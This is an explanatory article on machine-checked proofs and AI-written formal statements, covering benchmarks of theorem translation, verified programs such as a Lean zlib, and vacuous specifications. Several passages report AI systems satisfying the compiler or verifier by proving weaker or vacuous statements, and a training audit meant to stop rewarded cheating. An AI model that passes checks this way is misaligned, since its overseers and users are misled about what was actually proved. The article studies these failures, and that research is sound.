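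Even when a formal theorem matches the one in the paper, its proof may differ from the paper's. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper and Lean code for OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using up to four more derivatives of the input. The closest Lean version needs five more, so it is weaker, and its proof is somewhat different. Bastounis and colleagues also gave ChatGPT a deliberately faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors.

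Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Navier–Stokes paper needs the same peer review as any other. They are right, because the fact that similar lemmas compile in Lean does not mean the paper's own lemmas have been checked. But they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim to have found a mistake in the paper.

### How much there is to read

An expert can quickly compare the formal and informal versions of a short statement built on Mathlib, like the Riemann hypothesis. The comparison is far harder for the classification of finite simple groups. Finite groups describe the symmetries of objects, and the simple ones are the pieces from which all the others are built. The classification says that every finite simple group belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups.

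The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification in 2026. The statement is only a few lines long, but its file imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. These include definitions of most of the sporadic groups, which Mathlib does not yet have. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. The 10,000 lines behind the Hodge conjecture pose the same problem, since Mathlib lacks several of the concepts it uses.

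Software can at least find the lines that a reader needs to check. Shen and colleagues built a tool that starts with a theorem's statement, collects every definition it mentions, then every definition those mention, and so on until it reaches Mathlib. It leaves out the proofs, which cannot affect what the statement means. For the theorem with the missing dimension, the tool kept 24 of the project's 4,550 declarations. Across the OpenAI results, the median statement depended on 17 declarations from its own project, though one depended on 1,041. A specialist could read 17 declarations in a sitting, but the simple-groups statement would still take much longer because all of its 5,600 lines need checking.

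### A proof as evidence for the statement

Buzzard says that Axiom's proof of the classification is by far the strongest evidence that Axiom stated it correctly. If a slip in the definition of one sporadic group made it describe some other group, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no one could prove it. A proof therefore rules out every slip that would make the statement false. Trying to prove the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, or the claim about matrices, would have exposed those mistakes too.

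A proof doesn't give such protection against mistakes that make a statement weaker. If the definition of one sporadic group were so loose that many other groups fitted it, the list would cover more than it should, and the classification would be easier to prove. The theorem with the missing dimension and the vacuous problem about repeating patterns both have valid proofs. Someone could rule out a loose definition by proving, for example, that all groups that fit it are essentially the same and have the right number of elements.

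The proof is also weaker evidence when the system that wrote it also chose the statement. In *ShadowBench*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to write a formal statement and proof for each of 178 informal theorems, at postgraduate to research level. The best system, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 with extra tools for Lean, produced code that compiled for 110 problems (61.8%), but only 20 of its statements (11.2%) passed a test of equivalence to the intended theorem. Another 20 were too weak, because they followed from the intended theorem but did not imply it. Five were too strong, and for the other 65 the test did not establish implication in either direction.

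All 110 statements came with proofs that Lean accepted, but fewer than one in five stated what was meant. An AI that can't prove the intended theorem can still get its code to compile by proving a different one. Buzzard's argument is therefore most convincing when someone settles the statement before the search for a proof begins, as Mathlib's contributors did for the Riemann hypothesis.

### Measuring faithfulness

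**Expert reading.** Researchers judge every other method by whether it agrees with experts, but experts are slow and do not always agree with each other. When three reviewers read the same 59 translations for *Beyond Compilation*, each pair agreed on 76% to 91% of them. Majorities also make mistakes. In a different set of translations from the same study, most reviewers accepted one that had dropped the condition a ≤ b, and Lean confirmed the statement was false without it.

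**Model judges.** A language model can compare the informal and formal versions and grade the match. Zhang and colleagues counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10. They applied this rule to translations by an agent built from GPT-5.2, with tools for drafting translations, searching Mathlib and reading Lean's error messages. Of the 227 textbook statements, the agent's translations compiled for 198 (87.2%), and the judges accepted 131 (57.7%).

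Three reviewers then read the 67 translations that had compiled but that the judges had rejected. They agreed that 54 were unfaithful and found the other 13 acceptable. An expert read 70 of the translations the judges had accepted and confirmed that 67 were faithful. Based on these rates, about 61% of the agent's translations were probably faithful, slightly more than the share the judges accepted and far less than the share that compiled.

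Much of the gap came from the agent's attempts to satisfy the compiler. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. With Lean's error messages as its only tool, it produced 203, and the judges accepted 127. The error messages nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but they also raised the number rejected from 9 to 76. In one run on a theorem about complex logarithms, the agent translated a condition about loops into a statement that is always true. Across all runs with error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of the translations that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably took more steps, so the editing may not explain the whole difference.

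A fixed judge becomes less informative as translators improve. Zhang and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools. Over 94% of each model's translations compiled, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83% of the statements for each. Two recent models reviewed the 54 rejections, found only 4 real translation errors, and attributed most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. One of the reviewers was Opus 5.5, so some of the translations it reviewed were its own. Some evidence of judge error does not depend on any reviewer, since GPT-5.2 gave different grades to the two translations in each of nine pairs that were proved equivalent in Lean.

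This is what one should expect when errors become rare. Let e be the share of compiled translations that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful ones that the judge wrongly rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it wrongly accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

If a checker rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones, then 79% of its rejections are real errors when the translator gets 30% wrong. When the translator gets 1% wrong, only 8% of rejections are real errors, and someone checking them would spend most of their time on false alarms.

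**Equivalence to a reference.** If an expert has already written a faithful formal version, software can try to prove that it and the new statement imply each other. Such a proof is not enough by itself, because any two proved theorems are equivalent in ordinary logic. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem and 1 + 1 = 2 imply each other, since each can be proved without assuming the other. A useful test therefore has to allow only limited proofs that get from one statement to the other without proving the theorem afresh. Zhang and colleagues limited the search and checked that each proof used the statement it started from.

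Because of these limits, the software misses many real equivalences. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 183 pairs of translations of the same textbook statements, all of which their judges had accepted. It proved equivalence for all 46 pairs written in essentially the same way, but for only 67 of the 137 pairs written differently. It left the other 70 unresolved, which does not show that they differ in meaning.

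**Auxiliary theorems.** ShadowBench replaces one large comparison with several small ones. Experts start from a correct formal theorem and list simpler results, called shadows, that follow from it and together imply it. For the theorem that x² + y² is at least 2xy, with equality exactly when x = y, one shadow can be the inequality and another the equality condition. A translation passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it. A translation that omits the equality condition fails because it does not imply the second shadow, and one that adds an unrelated claim fails because, although it implies both shadows, they do not imply it.

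The proofs linking the theorem and its shadows are mostly written in advance and are usually very short, so a translation can't pass just because it is true. An AI model drafts the shadows, and Lean checks that together they are equivalent to the theorem. The drafts were complete for 85% of problems, and preparing the checks took an average of about ten minutes per problem. The same checks can then score any number of translations.

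Han and colleagues compared the methods' judgments with those of two experts. In the table below, precision is the share of the statements a method accepted that the experts also accepted, and recall is the share of the statements the experts accepted that the method also accepted. The ProofNet columns cover undergraduate exercises translated by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

| Method | ShadowBench precision | ShadowBench recall | ProofNet precision | ProofNet recall |
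|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code compiles | 18% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Model judges, majority vote | 24% | 9% | 87% | 89% |
| Proved equivalent to a reference | 40% | 19% | 89% | 65% |
| Auxiliary theorems | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

The model judges did far worse on ShadowBench than in *Beyond Compilation*, where experts confirmed about 96% of what the judges accepted. ShadowBench statements are longer, often have several conclusions and come with extra definitions. Few of the translations were faithful, which also lowers precision. A judge that does well on textbook exercises may therefore be unreliable on research mathematics, where people most need help.

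The auxiliary theorems did best, but they depend on the experts starting from a correct formal theorem. Han and colleagues had to withdraw one problem after finding an error in its reference statement. Requiring a correct formalization in advance is reasonable for a benchmark, but it makes the method little help to someone translating a new result for the first time.

New results often need new definitions too, and these are harder to get right when they depend on long chains of earlier ones. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) collects about 52,000 theorems, definitions, proofs, examples and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks and maps which concepts each one depends on. The best systems tested correctly translated 9.8% of statements and 16.7% of definitions. On about 700 items with the longest dependency chains, the best system translated 2.6% correctly.

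These were open models much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, and most of their translations did not compile. The scores are also rough, because the faithfulness ratings came from a model that matched human labels on only 75% of statements and 80% of definitions in a separate test. The drop on long chains is more informative than the scores, since each concept missing from Mathlib requires a new definition, which adds a chance of error.

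### When the source has more than one meaning

A verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful" assumes that the informal text has one clear meaning. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (October 2026), Feng, Mao and colleagues add a third verdict, "undecidable", for cases where the available text has several reasonable readings and the formal statement is faithful to only some of them.

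One example is a linear algebra exercise about a vector space V. The exercise does not say which numbers V uses, but the author explains earlier in the book that they may be real or complex. The Lean version in ProofNet covers only complex numbers. Someone who saw the exercise alone could not tell whether this was right. The experts behind ProofNet accepted the Lean version, and a later group of experts corrected it.

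Feng and colleagues tested whether AI models notice such gaps. They took 146 pairs of informal and formal statements and removed the surrounding text, which left 85 pairs where the faithfulness of the translation could not be determined. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, recognised only 28.2% of these. Astra had enough mathematical ability to judge the translations. When the researchers gave each pair context that made the translation faithful, and separately context that made it unfaithful, Astra judged both versions correctly in 96.9% of cases. Without the context, it usually picked one interpretation and gave a confident verdict, so a person who relied on that verdict would not know that the model had made a choice.

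Feng and colleagues also asked models to identify each fault in translations that came with full context. Astra distinguished faithful translations from unfaithful ones with a balanced accuracy of 93.1%, but it found every fault in only 34.3% of the unfaithful ones. When a translation had two or more faults, Astra found them all 4.5% of the time. Correcting the faults a model reports may therefore leave others in place, so the corrected statement should be checked again.

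Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. By their measure, the task is harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. The result concerns the worst case, and does not show how often real papers contain ambiguities that their authors could not easily clear up. Automatic reviewers can leave hard cases to a person, as Shen and colleagues' reviewer does by labeling a statement "undetermined" when the evidence is insufficient.

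### Unfaithful statements as training problems

A bad translation can still be useful for training an AI to prove theorems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by attempting a very large number of problems in Lean. People had written far too few formal statements for this, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million informal problems into about 80 million Lean statements (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). The researchers did not need all of these statements to be faithful.

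The training system randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove a statement. Lean checked every attempt, and AlphaProof learned from both successful proofs and successful disproofs. The false version of Fermat's Last Theorem would have been a good exercise, though an easy one, because setting a, b and c to 0 disproves it. Lean checks an attempt correctly whether or not the statement matches the original problem, so a mistranslation does not teach the model to accept bad reasoning. A mistranslation can still waste effort, because a vacuous statement has a trivial proof and probably teaches little. A model trained mostly on such statements would get little practice at hard problems.

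Faithfulness mattered again when the researchers tested AlphaProof. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof (for example, "find all functions such that…"), so each needed a proposed answer before there was a statement to prove. Gemini proposed hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones, then tried to prove the rest. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

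## Programs proved correct against a specification

A theorem about a program can state that whenever the input meets certain conditions, the output will meet certain others. A machine can check the proof much as it checks a proof about numbers. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) divides a verified program into three parts: a specification that describes the intended behaviour in a formal language, the code that the computer runs, and a proof that the code satisfies the specification.

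### A linear search in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The Dafny program below performs a linear search, which means checking the items of a list one by one until the right number turns up:

```
method Find(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (i: int)
  requires exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == key
  ensures 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == key
{
  i := 0;
  while a[i] != key
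    invariant 0 <= i < a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != key
    decreases a.Length - i
  {
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, a condition the input must meet. Here the number `key` must be somewhere in the list `a`. The `ensures` line is a postcondition, a condition that must hold when the program finishes. Here `i` must be a position in the list, counting from 0, and the item at that position must be `key`. These two lines, with the types in the first line, are the specification.

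The two `invariant` lines and the `decreases` line belong to the proof, and the computer ignores them when it runs the program. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before the loop starts and again after every pass. The first invariant is that `i` is a position in the list, and the second is that `key` is not at any earlier position. The verifier has to establish four things:

1. The invariants hold at the start, when `i` is 0. The precondition guarantees that the list is not empty, so 0 is a position in it, and there are no earlier positions.
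2. Each pass preserves the invariants. If `key` is neither before position `i` nor at it, it must come later, so `i + 1` is also a position in the list and `key` is not before it.
3. The postcondition holds when the loop stops. The loop stops only when the item at `i` is `key`, and the first invariant supplies the rest.
4. The loop does stop, because the number of remaining items falls with every pass and cannot fall below zero.

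The first two steps are a proof by induction, so they cover lists of every length.

The loop never checks whether it has reached the end of the list, so it would run off the end if `key` were missing. If someone deletes the precondition, Dafny rejects the program. With the precondition in place, Dafny rejects any Dafny code that calls `Find` without establishing that `key` is in the list. But code in another language can call the compiled program with a missing key, and the proof does not cover that case.

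Deleting the second invariant also makes Dafny reject the program, although the program still works. Dafny verifies a loop using only its invariants, and without the second one it can't prove that the search hasn't already passed `key`. A rejection may therefore mean that the proof is incomplete, even though the code is correct.

A tester might run `Find` on the list 4, 7, 9 with 9 as the key and check that it returns 2. That test covers only one list, and there are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ lists of just ten 32-bit numbers. In ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer describes a more realistic case, a decompressor for the Zstandard file format. One function builds a table that the decompressor uses to read the data, and the format's official description includes three sample tables for testing it. The programmer ran those tests and also used AI to prove in Lean that every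 table the function can build has the right size and never refers to an entry that doesn't exist.

### Automatic verifiers and Lean

Dafny writes out the four steps for the programmer as logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If the solver shows that no values could make a step fail, it has proved the step. Verus works similarly for programs in Rust, a language used for systems software.

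The solver often needs more help than two invariants. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) describes a short function that checks whether a list is in ascending order and contains no number more than twice. Its Verus proof relies on 17 supporting lemmas. One of them states that if three consecutive items are equal, that number occurs at least three times, a fact so obvious that a person would hardly think to mention it.

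A solver can also run for hours without reaching an answer. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, adds that a solver's proof may break after an update or a small edit to the specification that doesn't change its meaning. De Moura has a stake in Lean, but he also created Z3, one of the best-known SMT solvers.

Lean requires the author of a proof to supply more of the argument than a solver-based tool like Verus does, but it shows exactly what remains to be proved after each step. Other programs can recheck a finished Lean proof, whereas only Verus can recheck a Verus result. The extra work used to be a strong reason to prefer a solver, but it matters less when AI does it.

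### How much AI can prove

Bursuc and colleagues use "vericoding" for the task of writing code that meets a given specification, along with a proof that it does. Their benchmark, released in September 2025, contains 12,504 specifications. They ran nine models on the tasks that passed their quality checks, usually allowing five attempts per task and showing the model the verifier's error messages after each failure. Counting a task as solved if any model succeeded, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively.

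These figures don't rank the languages precisely, because the three sets of tasks overlap but aren't identical. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean came last because the Lean code that models had trained on was mostly mathematics. They also suggest that Verus is harder than Dafny partly because Rust's integers have a maximum size, so a proof has to show that `i + 1` won't overflow, while Dafny's integers have no limit. They inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak, so some of the successes solved an easier problem than intended.

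Models improved quickly at the narrower task of adding proof hints to finished Dafny programs. The best score on the DafnyBench benchmark rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model in the vericoding study. In June 2026, *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues) reported 92.7% for a system that repeatedly revises its work in response to the verifier. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) used a verifier's verdicts as the reward in training. Its model went from 66.1% to 93.5% at generating code for DafnyBench problems it had not trained on. A separate audit could overrule the verifier, to avoid rewarding the model for cheating.

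*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) separates the work into specification, code and proof. It has 1,006 programming competition problems, each with an English description and an expert-reviewed specification, Rust code and Verus proof. Ten models had one attempt at each task, and GPT-5.5 scored best on all four tasks below.

| Task | What the model receives | What counts as success | GPT-5.5 |
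|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code | English description | The program passes every test, taking at most a second for each | 97.51% |
| Write the specification | English description | The precondition is equivalent to the experts' version, and the postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones | 57.16% |
| Write the proof | Correct specification and correct code | Verus accepts the proof, and the model has changed nothing else | 13.82% |
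| Write all three | English description | The specification and code pass the checks above, and Verus accepts the proof | 6.76% |

The first figure, 97.51%, comes from tests, so programs that passed may still be wrong on untested inputs. Multiplying the three separate scores gives 7.7%, close to the combined score, so failures on the three parts seem to have been roughly independent.

The proof score was low partly because the models had only one attempt. On a subset of 200 problems, Xie and colleagues let GPT-5.5 revise its proofs in response to Verus's error messages, and its score rose from 14.5% after one round to 48.5% after ten. With ten fresh attempts and no error messages, it scored only 20.5%.

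By October, proofs at this level were no longer a bottleneck. The company Asymptotic makes Rust-Prover, a tool that translates Rust code and its specification into Lean. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, turned 1,007 VeriContest problems into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The agents could run Lean without limit while they worked, so this result is not directly comparable with a single attempt. Working directly in Verus, with up to ten attempts per problem, Opus 5.5 also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. The published Verus proofs might have been in its training data, but no Lean proofs of the theorems existed before.

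Larger projects are still difficult. Silva and colleagues took 60 verified results from six open-source Verus projects and removed the supporting proofs and lemmas in stages, creating a series of increasingly hard tasks for each result. GPT-6 Sol proved 52 of the 60 results even with every supporting lemma removed. But it could reliably solve only 35% of the tasks, because its eight failures were on results with long series. The longest series has 894 tasks and is for a result about four programs that manage a shared cluster of computers. The original proof of that result uses 655 lemmas. Sol could reliably solve the first 23 tasks in the series.

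Each attempt had a $5 limit, which probably accounts for some of Sol's failures. It doesn't explain all of them, because the cheaper GPT-6 Luna also scored 35%, and in one of the experiments Luna failed on the same large projects without reaching the limit. When Sol succeeded, it restated only 11% of the missing lemmas and otherwise proved the result in its own way.

All the later proof results start from a specification that someone else wrote. Verus's error messages help a model correct its proofs, but they don't show whether the specification is right.

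### The verified zlib

Zlib is a compression library written in C that many programs use. In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude produce a version in Lean, with little human guidance. Claude first wrote a readable implementation, which passed zlib's existing test suite. It then stated and proved theorems about the code. Finally, it began a faster version that it would prove equivalent to the first.

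The main theorem is about a round trip. Its conclusion is:

```
ZlibDecode.decompressSingle (ZlibEncode.compress data level) = .ok data
```

In words, if you compress data at any compression level and then decompress it, you get the original data back without an error. The theorem's only condition is that the data must be smaller than 1024 × 1024 × 1024 bytes, or about 1.07 billion.

In slides from March 2026, de Moura describes the code as proved correct "for every possible input", which overlooks the limit on data size. He explains elsewhere that this limit comes from Claude's proof, not from compression itself. The proof used "fuel", a cap on the number of steps, and Claude chose a data size for which the fuel would be sufficient. De Moura expected such limits to disappear as AI and Lean improved.

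The theorem also leaves out much of what people want from zlib. It does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the original, so two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. It does not require the output to follow the zlib format either, so two functions that shared a private format would satisfy it even if no other program could read their files. The test suite provides evidence that the output follows the zlib format, but only for the cases it contains.

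A third omission, which matters for security, is that the theorem covers only compressed data from the matching compressor. A decompressor in everyday use also receives damaged files and files that an attacker has designed to make it fail.

### Two bugs outside the proof

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer had Claude look for bugs in the Lean version of zlib in April. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up. Claude used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. It found two bugs in about 19 hours and 105 million runs.

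One was in the part of the program that opens ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. A ZIP file contains a header that gives the size of its contents. The program tried to reserve that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the actual file, so a 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes could crash it.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime needs 24 more for its own records, so it calculates n + 24 using 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If a file's header gives a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1, the total is 23. The runtime would then reserve 23 bytes and might read far more data into them, overwriting whatever was next in memory. This is a buffer overflow, a kind of bug that attackers often exploit, and every version of Lean 4 up to then had it.

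Neither bug contradicts the round-trip theorem, which is about data already in memory and within the size limit. The fuzzing found no memory errors in the verified compression code. As kirancodes.me points out, researchers who tested the verified C compiler CompCert in 2011 similarly found no bugs in its verified optimisation stages but some in its unverified front end.

Users may not know where the verified part of a program ends. In February 2026, Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) quotes CE Labs' reply that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Both companies could be right about the bugs if Symbolic Software uses "verified code" to mean the whole library and CE Labs uses it to mean only the parts with proofs.

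### Does a proof apply to a machine?

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised related objections to program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, discussing it, simplifying it and using the result in other work. Proofs about programs, they argued, are so long and dull that nobody would do this for them. They also pointed out that requirements start out informal, so the step from a requirement to a formal specification must itself be informal.

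The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof can guarantee what will happen when a program runs. A proof can show what an algorithm does on an abstract machine, whose behaviour follows from axioms. But a real computer is a physical object, and people can learn how it behaves only through observation, which is fallible.

The first part of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's argument no longer holds up well, because a small checker can go through all three million lines of a proof that nobody would choose to read. Their point about informal requirements still stands, however good the checker is.

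Fetzer was right about physical machines. The usual reply is that a proof confines errors to its assumptions. De Moura argues that when verified software breaks, the specification lets people see exactly which assumption failed. The zlib case supports this, since both bugs were in parts the proofs did not cover. But not all of these assumptions were stated. The theorem includes the size limit but does not mention the C++ runtime, so a user has to already know that the program depends on it.

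Engineers can test an assumption they can't prove. Amazon has a Lean model of Cedar, its language for deciding who may access what, but customers use a separate version written in Rust. According to de Moura's slides from May 2026, Amazon compares the two on about 100 million random inputs every night. Serbanuta and colleagues ran some of their Lean translations on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched that of the original Rust program. Fetzer said people would always need this kind of evidence, but it now has to show only that two programs behave alike, because the proof covers whether one of them meets the specification.

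A proof can also rely on fewer assumptions if it is about the code that the processor runs. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. A compiler bug cannot undermine a proof about the compiler's output. Such a proof still relies on the assumption that the processor follows the formal description of its instructions, which could be false. But many proofs can share that description, so it is worth testing very thoroughly.

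### The forecast that proof will become cheap

Verification was once far too expensive for most software, because a proof would have cost more than the bugs it prevented. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel. As of 2009, proving its 8,700 lines of C correct had taken 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line of code.

In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann forecast that AI would make verification vastly cheaper and bring it into mainstream software engineering. He argued that language models are well suited to writing proofs because a checker rejects their mistakes and they can try again. He also expected demand for verification to grow, since people would rather have a proof that AI-generated code is correct than review it themselves. He suspected that the main obstacle would eventually be persuading engineers that the methods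 had become practical.

The forecast about cost has held up well. At seL4's rate, an expert would need more than three weeks to verify a 33-line program, the median length in VeriContest, while Opus 5.5's proofs typically cost a dollar or two. Kernel code is much harder to verify than a competition problem, so the real saving is smaller than this suggests, though clearly still large. The programmer at ImperialViolet reported in July 2026 that several models could prove the properties of the Zstandard table in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. However, the models had to change some of the code to make the proofs easier, and the finished decompressor was ten times slower than the standard one.

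*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines.

Kleppmann predicted that as proofs became automatic, the hard part would be writing the specification. Many recent successes avoided much of that difficulty. A security property such as "never write outside the memory you reserved" applies to almost any program, so nobody has to work out what each library is for. Cryptographic algorithms have detailed public standards, and Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs that code correctly implements them. Zlib has a published format, and VeriContest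 came with specifications. Most business software has nothing comparable, and Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their results will carry over to customers' code, where someone has to write the specification from scratch.

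## Testing the specification itself

A verifier can check code against a specification, but a programmer who writes the specification from scratch has nothing to check it against. In March 2026 Lahiri called this the central bottleneck in making AI-written code reliable, because only the user can make the final judgment about whether a specification is right. Automated checks can still provide evidence for that judgment.

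Lahiri's example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". One user might want to keep one copy of each number, so that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. Another might want every repeated number gone, which leaves 1, 3, 4. The second user could write this down in four ways, from the least complete to the most:

1. A test gives one input and its expected output, such as 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 4.
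2. A code contract is a general condition that the computer checks each time the program runs.
3. A logical contract is a condition in a language like Dafny or Verus, where a verifier can prove that it holds for all inputs.
4. A domain-specific language is a notation for one kind of task, in which the specification is so complete that software can generate the program from it. Lahiri cites a system that has produced verified programs for reading 20 network data formats this way.

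Lahiri suggests starting with a few tests at the points a model is most likely to misread, and going further where reliability matters more. Even partial specifications can be useful. AI-written postconditions caught about one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects.

### Too strong and too weak

As before, S is the set of input-output pairs a specification accepts, and U is the set of pairs the user would be happy with. A specification is too strong if some pairs in U are not in S, and too weak if some pairs in S are not in U. Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it isn't too strong and "complete" if it isn't too weak.

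A specification can be both at once. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, discuss a program that should return the largest number in a list but has a postcondition requiring only that the result not be negative. In Dafny, it could look like this:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

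Dafny accepts this program, which ignores its input and returns 0, because 0 is not negative. For the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0 instead of 7, so the postcondition is too weak. The postcondition is also too strong. It rules out −3, the largest number in the list −5, −3, so Dafny would not verify a program that found the maximum correctly.

The postcondition should instead require that the result be in the list and that no number in the list be larger. Without the first clause, it would accept 100 as the maximum of 5, 3, 7, and without the second it would accept 3.

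Nobody can list every pair in U, but a user can often supply a few. If G is a set of pairs known to be good and B a set known to be bad, then

- the share of G that the specification rejects is a sign of how far it is too strong, and
- the share of B that it accepts is a sign of how far it is too weak.

Suppose that for the list 5, 3, 7, the good output is 7 and the bad outputs are 0, 3 and −7, and that for the list −5, −3, the good output is −3. The faulty postcondition rejects one of the two good outputs and accepts two of the three bad ones. The corrected version classifies all five correctly.

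Someone has to know the right answer to write a correct input-output pair, but changing that output usually produces an incorrect pair with little extra work. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, used this method on 64 Dafny specifications for short programming problems. The tool altered each known output in up to five ways, for example by dropping an item from a list, and then used Dafny to check whether each output satisfied the postcondition. Dafny had to prove the answer because many postconditions include phrases like "for all" that a computer can't simply run.

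One of these specifications, written by GPT-4, was for finding the numbers that two lists share. It required every number in the result to appear in both lists, and no number to appear in the result twice. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the right result is 4, 5. The specification rejected 6, but it accepted 4 alone and 5 alone, because it didn't require the result to contain all the shared numbers. It scored 0.6, where 1 would mean it rejected every altered output. Human reviewers had given it their top label, "strong", and Lahiri found at least two more specifications with that label that were too weak.

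The examples can be wrong. One of the "good" tests gave the cube of 5 as 25, so the correct specification failed it. An altered output can also be right. For example, the shared numbers could also come in the order 5, 4, and a test that treated this as a mistake would penalise a good specification.

It is easy to leave such gaps even in a two-line specification. Lahiri gives a postcondition for a user who wants to remove repeated numbers: every number in the result must appear exactly once in the input, and every number that appears exactly once in the input must be in the result. For the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this postcondition accepts 1, 3, 4, but it also accepts 1, 1, 3, 4, which contains a duplicate.

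### Programs that verify without a postcondition

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often a verifier's approval was at all related to the program's purpose. They reproduced a 2025 method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and software translates it into Python after Dafny verifies it. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each problem in three collections of Python exercises, including HumanEval.

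They checked whether each program that Dafny accepted had a postcondition, and whether any postcondition mentioned a condition or function defined in a separately written specification. The last two rows of the table are shares of the accepted programs.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepted the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| The program had a postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
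| A postcondition referred to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the "verified" programs had no postcondition. Dafny had still proved some useful things about them, such as that they would eventually stop. The prompt put examples of correct behaviour in statements that Dafny assumes to be true during verification and tests only when the program runs. Dafny had therefore not proved that the programs gave the right answers, even on those examples.

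Vempaty and colleagues object to reporting the 99.1% as if it measured correctness. They don't blame the method they reproduced, because its prompt showed the model an example without a postcondition and the model copied the pattern. They also warn that the 1.9% isn't a count of meaningful proofs, because a program can have a good postcondition that never mentions the separate specification, and a postcondition can mention a condition that is always true. The experiment used only one model, and it can't separate the effect of the prompt from the model's own tendencies.

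Most of the programs were right, or close to it. On HumanEval, 92.6% of all attempts passed the standard tests, and 77.4% passed a more demanding set. The evidence that the programs worked came from those tests, not from their being "verified".

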